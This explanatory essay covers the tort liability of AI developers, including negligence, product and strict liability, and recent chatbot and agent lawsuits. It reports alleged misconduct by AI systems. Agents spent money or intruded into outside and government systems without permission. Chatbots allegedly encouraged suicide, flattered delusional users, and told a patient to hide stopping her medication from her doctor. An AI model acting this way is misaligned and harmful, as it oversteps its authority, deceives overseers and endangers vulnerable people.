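# Legal liability of AI developers for harm, and the industry's opposition to it

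## What does it mean for an AI developer to be liable?

Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying money to the person who suffered it. An AI developer is a company that trains a model and releases it or offers access to it, and it is liable when a court can order it to pay someone the model injured. Most of the rules that decide this belong to tort law, which deals with civil wrongs, meaning acts or failures to act that harm a person or their property and give that person a right to sue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), American tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed many of its basic principles case by case, with legislatures adding statutes later. It therefore applies to new technology by default, even where no legislature has passed an AI law.

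A plaintiff who wins receives damages. Compensatory damages are meant to put the injured person back in the position they were in before the harm, so a defendant who carelessly causes $3,000 of property damage owes $3,000, and a court can add a sum for pain and suffering. The prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to be careful. Victims may care more about compensation, but much of the argument over AI liability is about this deterrent effect.

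Regulation and criminal law work differently from tort law. A regulator can require a safety practice in advance and fine a company for skipping it, even if nobody got hurt, and the fine goes to the government. A prosecutor brings a criminal case on behalf of the public, must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and can seek a prison sentence. In a tort suit, the victim sues and normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The victim can sue only after an injury, so a developer that takes absurd risks but injures no one owes no damages. The three overlap. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence in a tort suit.

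### A clinic loses its records

One hypothetical case can illustrate all the liability rules. A small clinic subscribes to a file-management service that runs on an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step computer tasks on its own. A receptionist tells the agent to reorganise the clinic's files. The agent wrongly identifies a folder of patient records as duplicates and permanently deletes it. Two days later, a doctor finds no allergy on file and prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. The patient ends up in intensive care.

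Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a report that Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, spent a user's money without authorisation.

The clinic's software depends on several companies. The developer trained the model. A cloud host owns the computers it runs on. The deployer is the software firm that built the model into a file-management service and sold the service. The clinic is the user, and the patient is a bystander who never chose the model and may never have heard of it.

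The companies and the clinic can use their contracts to shift losses among themselves. Software sellers usually do this with disclaimers. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay on Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball describes software as a field where products still come "as-is" and customers sign away most claims. The patient signed nothing with the developer, which is why tort law matters most for bystanders. Van der Merwe and colleagues stress that the general duty to take care does not come from contract, and that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

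### Negligence

Negligence is the default basis for liability. The patient would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty, that it breached the duty, that they suffered an injury the courts recognise, and that the breach caused the injury.

Duty is easy to establish here because the injury is physical. The claim would be much weaker if the patient had only lost money, because courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. The clinic would face the same reluctance if it sued over the revenue it lost while rebuilding its files.

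Breach means a failure to take reasonable care. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reproduces, tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. They may look at what other developers do, at expert opinion and at any safety rules in force. The best-known attempt to make the idea precise comes from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, in which Judge Learned Hand compared three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

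B < P × L.

Suppose the developer could have made the agent ask for confirmation before every permanent deletion, for $50,000 a year, and that this would have prevented accidents like the clinic's. If such an accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would do $10 million of harm, the expected harm is $100,000 a year, and the developer should have paid for the precaution. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $10,000 a year, so a developer that went without the precaution was not negligent and owes the patient nothing, even though the patient is just as ill.

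To prove causation, the patient must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, not just that the agent deleted the file. If the developer's fault was skipping a round of tests, the patient has to argue that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. This may be hard to prove when nobody can trace the system's inner workings, although Ramakrishnan notes that judges often relax the requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. The link between the breach and the injury must also be direct enough, which in practice usually means that the developer could have anticipated this sort of harm. The developer's lawyer would argue that the doctor could have asked the patient about allergies.

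If the doctor had asked and nobody had taken the penicillin, the patient would have no negligence claim, no matter how careless the developer had been.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to a short list of activities. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and carry a serious, foreseeable risk of physical harm even when people do it carefully.

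This argument would fail for the clinic's patient, because offices everywhere use software to tidy files, and a confirmation prompt or a backup removes most of the danger. The argument is stronger for a model that could, for example, attack a power grid on its own. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, contends that AI fits the doctrine because its makers admit that they do not know what it can do. Judges would have to stretch the existing rule to agree. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges rarely add to the list and typically refuse to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object after it has left the manufacturer's control.

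### Defective products

Product liability grew out of mass production, which left buyers unable to judge how goods were made. In the mid-twentieth century, American judges began to hold manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, put this rule into its Restatement (Second) of Torts. A Restatement summarizes the law for judges and binds nobody until a court adopts it. Most states adopted this one. Under its section 402A, reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a commercial seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product is liable even if it "exercised all possible care", and even to a person who never bought anything from it.

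Liability then depends on what counts as "defective". In 1998 the Institute's Third Restatement divided defects into three kinds, which lead to quite different lawsuits.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, as when one truck in ten thousand leaves the factory with a bad bolt. In the clinic's case, one server might hold a corrupted copy of the agent that erases files every other copy would have archived. Liability for such a defect really is strict, so it doesn't matter how careful the developer was. But computers are good at exact copying, so bad copies should be rare.

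A design defect is present in every unit. Suppose every copy of the agent can permanently erase files without confirmation. Under the Third Restatement, the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that omitting it made the product "not reasonably safe". The patient's expert proposes a folder that keeps deleted files for thirty days. The jury weighs the folder's drawbacks, including the expense of storage and the inconvenience to users, against the injuries it would prevent.

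A warning defect is the absence of reasonable instructions or warnings. Perhaps the developer knew that the agent confuses similar folders but never told customers to make a backup first. The patient would argue that the clinic would have made one if told to.

The weighing in the design claim is called the risk-utility test, and it again compares B with P × L. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, recall that when they drafted the Third Restatement they set out to capture Hand's formula in plain words. They kept "negligence" and "fault" out of the rule because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability, and because they did not want to be remembered as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability". So a judge can apply what is in substance a fault standard and still call it strict. The label has misled well-informed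 people such as Ball, who had to publish a correction after writing that strict liability covers design defects.

The jury still examines the developer's conduct in a negligence case and the product itself in a design case. Under the California instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, a patient need only prove that the design caused the harm, and the seller must then show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Product liability also applies to every commercial seller in the chain of distribution. It does not apply to a model that a developer uses only internally, because the developer has not sold or distributed it.

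States also disagree about how to decide whether a design is defective. A minority have asked whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Twerski and Henderson found that the great majority of states let a design claim reach a jury only with plausible evidence of a safer alternative. According to the description of Mark Geistfeld's NYU Law casebook, *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, most courts instead blend a risk-utility test into the consumer expectations test. The cost of a precaution matters under either account.

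AI may upset this arrangement. The Third Restatement treats a malfunction like a manufacturing defect: the product departed from what its maker evidently intended, so liability is strict. Geistfeld argues in The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (July 2026) that this rule works badly for AI, because developers write their safety measures as goals. An airbag that opens as specified has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is hurt, but an agent told never to destroy needed records malfunctions whenever it destroys one, however good the engineering. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax" on safety measures, and would ask instead whether the agent performed more dangerously than consumers expect once they have read an adequate warning. It is less clear what that test offers the patient, who never saw the warning. In the clinic's case, the deletion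 leads to strict liability if it counts as a malfunction and to a dispute over holding folders if it counts as a design choice.

All of this assumes that a model is a "product" in the first place, which courts have not settled.

### Who pays, how much, and who may sue

Several defendants may be liable for one injury. Suppose a jury sets the patient's damages at $2 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the deployer, 30% to the clinic and 20% to the developer. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $2 million from any of them, and whoever pays can try to recover the others' shares. If each defendant owes only its own share, the developer pays $400,000, and the patient goes without $1 million if the deployer is bankrupt. Many states have cut back joint and several liability, so which rule applies depends on where the clinic is.

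Punitive damages are meant to punish the developer and come on top of compensation. Courts reserve them for outrageous conduct, which includes reckless indifference to other people's rights, such as shipping the agent despite reports of the same deletions at other clinics. The Supreme Court requires the amount to be reasonable and proportionate to the harm.

A private right of action lets injured people sue under a statute. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots contains one. Where a statute has none, only officials can enforce it, though an injured person may still have an ordinary negligence claim.

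### The range of possible rules

Legislators can change any of these rules for AI, and Congress can override state tort law entirely, which lawyers call preemption. The main options are listed below, from most to least favorable to developers, with how each would treat the clinic's patient. Under every option except immunity, the patient must also prove injury and causation.

| Rule | What the patient must prove about the developer | The clinic's case |
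|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Nothing would be enough | The patient looks to the deployer, the clinic or the doctor |
| Recklessness | It knew of a serious risk and disregarded it | The patient wins if the developer ignored reports of earlier deletions |
| Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care | The patient wins if a careful developer would have added a confirmation step |
| Defect | The product had a flaw in manufacture, design or warnings | The patient wins with a corrupted copy, or with proof of a reasonable safer design or a missing warning |
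| Strict liability | Nothing more | The patient wins |

Immunity has precedents in other industries. Ball mentions the liability waiver for makers of COVID vaccines and Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. A legislature can also choose an intermediate rule. It can keep negligence but make the developer prove that it was careful, grant immunity only to developers that meet certain conditions (a safe harbor), or reserve strict liability for catastrophes.

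Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is currently the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Since 2024, the American Law Institute has been drafting principles for AI that cover only bodily injury and property damage. Geistfeld, who leads the work with Ramakrishnan, explained in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that the project is not another Restatement because there were not yet enough decided cases to restate.

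## What can people harmed by an AI model claim in court today?

There are many lawsuits, though decided cases may be scarce. Most of the American suits over deaths and injuries concern chatbots. The plaintiffs are usually relatives of someone who died by suicide or was killed by a chatbot user, and they sue under ordinary state negligence and product liability law. Judges have let some of these claims past the opening stage. No appeals court appears to have ruled on the main defenses, and the best-known case ended in a settlement.

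### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people chat with invented characters played by a language model. Sewell Setzer III started using it in 2023, shortly after turning 14, and became attached to a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after the bot encouraged him to "come home" to it. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. She alleged that the company had no proper safeguards to keep her son from becoming so attached to a character, and that it did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

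The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 she let most of the claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the plaintiff has not yet proved anything.

Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its features, such as the lack of an age check or of a way to report problems, but not for claims about ideas the characters expressed. She also held that the defendants had a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app. Garcia lost on one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Conway did not find the company's conduct outrageous enough.

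Conway kept Google in the case as the possible maker of a defective component, even though Google did not run Character.AI. Garcia had alleged that the underlying model was invented at Google and that Google helped build it into the app. The law professor Eric Goldman objected to this on his blog, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argued that under this ruling, any developer that lets other firms build on its model could become strictly liable for what those firms sell.

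The court had scheduled a jury trial for November 2026, according to *Tracker of tort lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025), a running list of AI litigation on the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The parties settled before trial, announcing a "mediated settlement in principle" in January 2026 (Florida filing, quoted in Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*). The defendants settled four similar cases in New York, Colorado and Texas at the same time, and did not disclose the terms. In October, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reported that Character.AI was bankrupt.

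So no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death. Conway is a federal trial judge, so her ruling does not bind other courts. Her order still matters in practice because it showed plaintiffs' lawyers how to word a complaint.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about methods. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) notes that the complaint also raises the question of whether warning signs detected by OpenAI's monitoring should have changed how the product behaved. The Raines pleaded defective design and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence. If a judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the negligence claims survive.

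More families have since sued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five suits for the wrongful deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In four of them, the plaintiffs also claim negligence per se, under which violating a safety law counts as a failure to take reasonable care. They cite a California criminal statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

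In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases into one proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, to avoid litigating the same questions in each. Coordination does not decide whether the plaintiffs are right. They all allege what National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls "sycophantic design". They say OpenAI built a model that pleases and agrees with people, including people who are delusional or suicidal, and rushed it to market without enough testing.

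In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expects to be added to the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, who died after months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. The plaintiffs in the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived what they describe as AI-induced psychosis. Survivors with purely psychological injuries may have a harder time bringing product liability claims in some states. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defense side, cites a federal judge in New York who dismissed gambling-addiction claims against DraftKings because New York product liability law requires a physical injury.

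On November 7, 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 13 product liability suits against AI companies, eight against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google. A year later, a single school shooting had led to 41 such suits, so the earlier count is now far too low.

None of the ChatGPT cases appears to have gone to trial. The law firm Jones Walker expected rulings in late 2026 that could end some AI claims altogether.

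### Is a chatbot a product or a service?

If a court classifies a chatbot as a pure service, plaintiffs lose product liability rules such as California's requirement that sellers justify a design, and they have to prove carelessness. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that under the Third Restatement, services, "even when provided commercially, are not products". Commentators have still urged courts to treat software as a product.

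OpenAI has consistently argued that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. In the school-shooting litigation, it called ChatGPT a dynamic online service, in contrast to a static, tangible product, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company made the same argument in Florida, saying that ChatGPT cannot be a defective product because it is not a product.

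Conway's compromise in *Garcia* was to separate an app's features from its ideas. Goldman thinks this line is illusory, because nobody can discuss a chat app's defects without discussing what it does. This objection is stronger against the ChatGPT plaintiffs than it was against Garcia, because an age check is separate from the conversation. Sycophancy, the model's tendency to flatter, is also a design choice, and OpenAI can measure it and train it away. But users encounter it only in the model's words, so even a judge who fully accepted Conway's test would have no obvious way to classify it.

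If plaintiffs lose the product argument, they are unlikely to get strict liability some other way. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts probably would not impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* explains that plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the industry's norms for all of these are still forming. Calo thinks negligence liability can still have some effect, because in computer security it has already pushed companies toward better testing and controls.

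### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 shields websites from liability only for other people's content, so whether it covers a chatbot depends on who provided the chatbot's answer. The user wrote the prompt and other people wrote the training data, but the developer's model composed the answer. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* rates a Section 230 defense as highly unlikely to succeed, and a new reply written for one user seems hard to classify as someone else's content. However, no court seems to have directly decided whether Section 230 protects generated text.

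Plaintiffs try to avoid the question by suing over design, a tactic that has worked against social media companies. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor, and on June 9, 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that the judge refused because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff, whatever content was on it. Meta expects to win on appeal. Even if it does, people suing AI companies can argue, as social media plaintiffs cannot, that the company's own system wrote the text.

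Arguing that the text is the developer's own can also help the developer defend it as its own speech, since the First Amendment protects speech by companies. But if companies claim the words as their expression, they will find it harder to disown them under Section 230 or in a defamation case. Goldman suggests that this is why the defendants in *Garcia* relied on their users' right to *receive* speech and left open who was speaking.

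Conway allowed them to invoke that right but declined to hold, "at this stage", that a language model's output is speech. Goldman found this baffling because he sees stringing words together as speech. The free-speech group FIRE supported the company's request for an immediate appeal. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* sets out its argument that the First Amendment protects expression made with AI just as it protects expression made with any other tool. The case settled before an appeals court ruled on the question. Meanwhile, an Illinois court had rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, partly because expression does not lose its protection when it is made engaging.

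Goldman and FIRE are probably right that an AI model's output is speech in some sense, but suits over speech can succeed. People recover damages for defamation, for example, though free-speech law makes them prove more than they otherwise would. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over a false statement ChatGPT made about him and a lawsuit. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial because Walters had no evidence of "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. If judges apply similar reasoning to suits over suicide, the families may have to prove something closer to recklessness than to ordinary carelessness.

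OpenAI has again raised the First Amendment as a defense in suits over two mass shootings, and the plaintiffs are contesting it. In one suit, a widow told a federal court in Florida that free speech cannot shield the company (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

### Proving causation when nobody can explain the model

In the chatbot cases, the model's opacity is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the conversation is usually saved and the jury can read the model's replies. It is harder to determine whether the person would have come to harm anyway.

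In one wrongful death lawsuit, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, wrote her a 25-day schedule for stopping her seizure medication and told her not to mention it to her doctor. She died in February 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and the complaint states that the drug in her blood was at a fifth of the minimum effective level.

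The parents can argue causation from the messages and the blood test without explaining how GPT-4o works internally. To show that an alternative design was possible, they cite OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. Under the rulebook, users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has less force. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a hard limit and could have put one on prescriptions. OpenAI has called the case heartbreaking and noted that it has since discontinued the model. It had not answered in court when the suit became public, and it could still argue that this kind of death also happens to patients who take their medication.

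If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that fact alone, without access to the underlying data, the law professor Anat Lior told Axios. Judges already reason this way about accidents that do not normally happen unless someone was careless. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a more structured version of this reasoning. A court would treat what the system was visibly pursuing, what it could predict and what safeguards it had as evidence of its makers' choices.

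Lior's example works because everyone agrees on what a car should do at a red light, but there is no such agreement about how a chatbot should reply to a lonely 15-year-old who asks whether life is suffering. The inference seems more promising for agents that delete files or break into computers, because the act itself looks like a failure.

### Victims who never used the model

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Their estates are suing OpenAI in different courts, and both allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including the belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked for the federal case to be dismissed as a duplicate, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Seeborg reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused a man's suicide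 and whether it caused his mother's death are not necessarily the same question, and he did not rule on either.

Bystanders have one clear advantage over users. Users have usually accepted terms of service that may send any dispute to a private arbitrator, while someone who never opened the app has not. In April 2025 a federal court in Texas stayed a case that two families had brought against Character.AI and ordered them into arbitration.

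People harmed by a user's crime have difficulty showing that the AI developer owed them a duty of care, because tort law does not normally require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime. The main test of how far this helps developers is the litigation over Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people on February 10, 2026, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's first ChatGPT account the previous June, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI did not contact them, because it concluded that the case fell below its threshold for telling the police.

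A special relationship can create an exception to the usual rule. California requires psychotherapists to act when a patient makes a credible threat against someone, and Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the attack, argued that OpenAI had a similar duty. In a filing of November 18, OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but a court could still extend the duty to a company that reads threats and has staff to assess them. Extending it might give companies a reason to monitor private conversations more closely, or to avoid looking at them.

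Plaintiffs can also argue that OpenAI created the danger. Thirty of the suits, all filed in September, allege that ChatGPT induced the shooter to attack, according to The Guardian (2026). This claim rests on the general duty of care and requires no special relationship, but it requires much stronger facts. OpenAI argues that from November 2025 the shooter's use of ChatGPT fell from about 30 messages a day to about three, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

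An American judge may never decide any of this, because OpenAI has also asked to move the litigation to British Columbia. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear that request on December 17.

The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raise the same issues, except that OpenAI argues it could not have known what the shooter planned. It also argues that a chatbot's maker is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the company asked the court on November 25 to dismiss the plaintiffs' amended complaints as well.

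Some bystanders lose only money. The insurer Nippon Life, for example, is suing OpenAI in Illinois to recover what it spent dealing with meritless court filings that someone wrote with ChatGPT's help. This looks like one of the weaker claims because the loss is purely financial.

### When the developer's own agent does the damage

In every case so far, a user had prompted the model, but in 2026 developers began to disclose incidents in which nobody outside the company had done so. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes reports by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, in some cases during the companies' own tests. OpenAI's agents reached American and Australian government systems, including an Australian Medicare data portal. Another OpenAI incident involved Hugging Face, a company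 that hosts AI models and datasets.

When a model harms someone during a developer's own test, the developer trained the model, set the task and chose the safeguards, so it has no customer to blame. It also has no contract with the victim. When a customer uses the model, the victim could blame several parties. For example, a user in Australia asked an AI agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. The person who lost the place could blame the user for the request, the deployer for the agent's permissions or the developer for the model.

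The victim cannot sue under product liability, which does not cover a model that the company has not sold or distributed. The victim can still sue for negligence, and perhaps under laws against computer intrusion. The loss may also be purely financial, such as the cost of investigating the breach and securing the system again.

The developer's best argument would be that it could not have foreseen what the agent did. Mukherjee and Chang warn that an agent's autonomy can protect developers by obscuring the foresight and intent that liability traditionally depends on. But the argument gets weaker with each disclosure. By September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and a developer that runs a similar test now can hardly claim the risk was unforeseeable. Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report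 that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing to keep releases on schedule. If a plaintiff could prove that, it would be strong evidence of negligence, and possibly of the recklessness that justifies punitive damages.

California has ruled out one version of the autonomy argument. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create strict liability, and defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that other people share the blame. In the clinic's case, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the agent had decided by itself to delete the folder, but it could still argue that a careful developer would not have expected the agent to mistake patient records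 for duplicates.

No victim of these intrusions seems to have won damages yet. State officials have moved faster. More than a dozen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa's attorney general has sued the company. The Iowa suit includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

### Suits that ask a court to stop a company

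Iowa's suit is one of eight that state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Florida had sued in June, and Texas has brought its own case. The October suits mainly allege that OpenAI deceived consumers by advertising ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, when it was not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Deception is easier to prove than wrongful death because the state has to show that the company misled consumers, but not that a particular conversation caused a suicide. However, the victims may get nothing from these suits. Texas, for example, wants financial penalties and a court order (Fox 7 Austin, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). OpenAI responded that it keeps improving its safeguards, and that states should set standards for the whole industry instead of for one company.

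An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Damages pay for harm that has already happened, and a company that can afford them may carry on as before. An injunction compensates nobody but governs what a company does next, and a company that disobeys it is in contempt of court, however rich it is. If a harm would be too large for any company to pay for, an order to stop beforehand may be the only useful remedy. Judges are careful with so strong a remedy, and before granting a temporary injunction they typically ask whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair, and how the order would affect the defendant and the public.

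Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a court order against OpenAI in late September. *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze, lists the terms. OpenAI would have to keep minors off ChatGPT, stop giving it human-like traits and stop advertising it as safe, accurate or reliable. It also could not develop new models until a third party had approved its safety guardrails. The article describes the penalty for refusing as a ban on releasing future models in Florida, which is much milder than a ban on developing them anywhere. A Florida judge would find the release ban far easier to justify, since OpenAI trains its models for the whole world.

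On November 12, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. They are suing under California's unfair-competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under this law, a court can issue injunctions and order a company to return money, but it cannot award damages. The law suits the nonprofits' purpose better than negligence would, because they can seek an injunction before a catastrophe happens. But a private plaintiff must show that it lost money or property because of the practice, and it is not obvious what the nonprofits have lost. Even if they can show a loss, they will be asking one trial judge to halt the main work of five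 companies over a harm that has not happened yet.

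## Should developers pay for all harm, or only when they were careless?

Economists usually judge a liability rule by the behavior it leads to. They take the benefits of an activity, subtract the cost of precautions and of the accidents that still happen, and prefer the rule that leaves the most. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) made the standard comparison on this basis, leaving out legal costs and questions of fairness. Its main result is that both rules can make a company equally careful, but only strict liability gives the company a reason to do less of a dangerous activity.

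### Precautions

Suppose releasing a model might cause $100 million of harm to bystanders, and the developer can choose between three levels of precaution. The expected harm is $100 million multiplied by the chance that the harm occurs.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost | Developer pays under negligence | Developer pays under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
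| None | $0 | 5% | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Basic | $1 million | 2% | $2 million | $3 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Full | $2.5 million | 1% | $1 million | $3.5 million | $2.5 million | $3.5 million |

The total cost is lowest with basic precautions. The Hand formula gives the same answer if a court applies it one step at a time. Basic precautions cost $1 million and prevent $3 million of expected harm, so omitting them is negligent. Going from basic to full precautions costs another $1.5 million but prevents only $1 million more, so a reasonable developer can stop at basic. A court that compared full precautions with doing nothing would wrongly require full precautions, because they cost $2.5 million in total and prevent $4 million of expected harm.

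Under negligence, a developer that takes basic precautions counts as careful and owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, so it pays only the $1 million for the precautions. Under strict liability it also expects to pay $2 million in damages, but basic precautions are still its cheapest option. The developer is therefore equally careful under both rules, but strict liability shifts the remaining $2 million of expected harm from bystanders to the developer.

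This assumes that the developer could pay $100 million and that the court knows the figures in the table. For a real frontier model, nobody knows whether the chance is 5% or 0.05%. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns against presuming that developers can predict their models' benefits when their lawyers will argue that the harm was unpredictable. Under strict liability, the developer has to estimate the chance instead of the jury, and it loses money if its estimate is too low.

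### The decision to release

Now suppose the developer would earn $2 million from the release, before paying for precautions or damages. Under negligence it spends $1 million on basic precautions, releases the model and keeps the other $1 million. Bystanders bear $2 million of expected harm, so society as a whole loses $1 million. Under strict liability the developer would expect to lose that $1 million itself, so it doesn't release the model.

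Shavell uses driving to illustrate the problem. A careful driver who owes nothing for accidents may go out on a whim, though every trip puts pedestrians at some risk. Similarly, if careful taxi drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, fares don't include the cost of those injuries and people take too many taxis. If careful AI developers owed nothing for harm, subscriptions would be too cheap for the same reason, and people would run too many agents.

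The choice between strict liability and negligence matters less when the victims are customers. Diners who know the risk of food poisoning consider it when deciding whether to eat out, so under negligence they still eat out about the right amount. If they underestimate the risk, they eat out too often. Bystanders aren't buying anything, so they can't limit the risk by buying less. Weil (2024) argues in *The limits of liability* that developers and their customers get most of the benefit of more capable AI models, while people who had no choice in the matter bear most of the risk.

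Victims can sometimes reduce the risk too, but strict liability gives them less reason to. Pedestrians who expect full compensation, for example, have no reason to walk less. Shavell proved that no rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done can get both sides to choose the right level of activity, so lawmakers have to decide whose behavior matters more. The clinic's patient could hardly have avoided the agent that deleted the allergy record, but the clinic could have kept it away from patient files. The economic case for strict liability is therefore stronger when the victims are bystanders than when they are businesses that chose to use the model.

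### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

The result of this example changes if the release also helps people who pay the developer nothing. If these benefits are worth $2 million, the release leaves society $1 million better off. The developer would release the model under negligence, but under strict liability it still expects to lose $1 million and so holds the model back.

Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defense of negligence, mainly on the grounds that strict liability charges developers for all of the harm when they collect only part of the benefit. General-purpose models are especially likely to help people who don't pay for them. Ramakrishnan is concerned with what companies let their models do as well as whether they release them. For example, a developer must decide how freely its model answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must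 pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will probably train the model to refuse far too often. But its interests are closer to the public's if it must pay only when it had no good reason to allow the answer.

Weil replies that the government should pay for the benefits separately. In the example, a $2 million grant for releasing the model would make the release profitable even under strict liability. Ramakrishnan objects that such a grant would have to reward exactly the behavior that liability discourages, and that targeting it this way would take a great deal of expertise. A general research grant that the developer keeps whether or not it releases the model would not change its decision.

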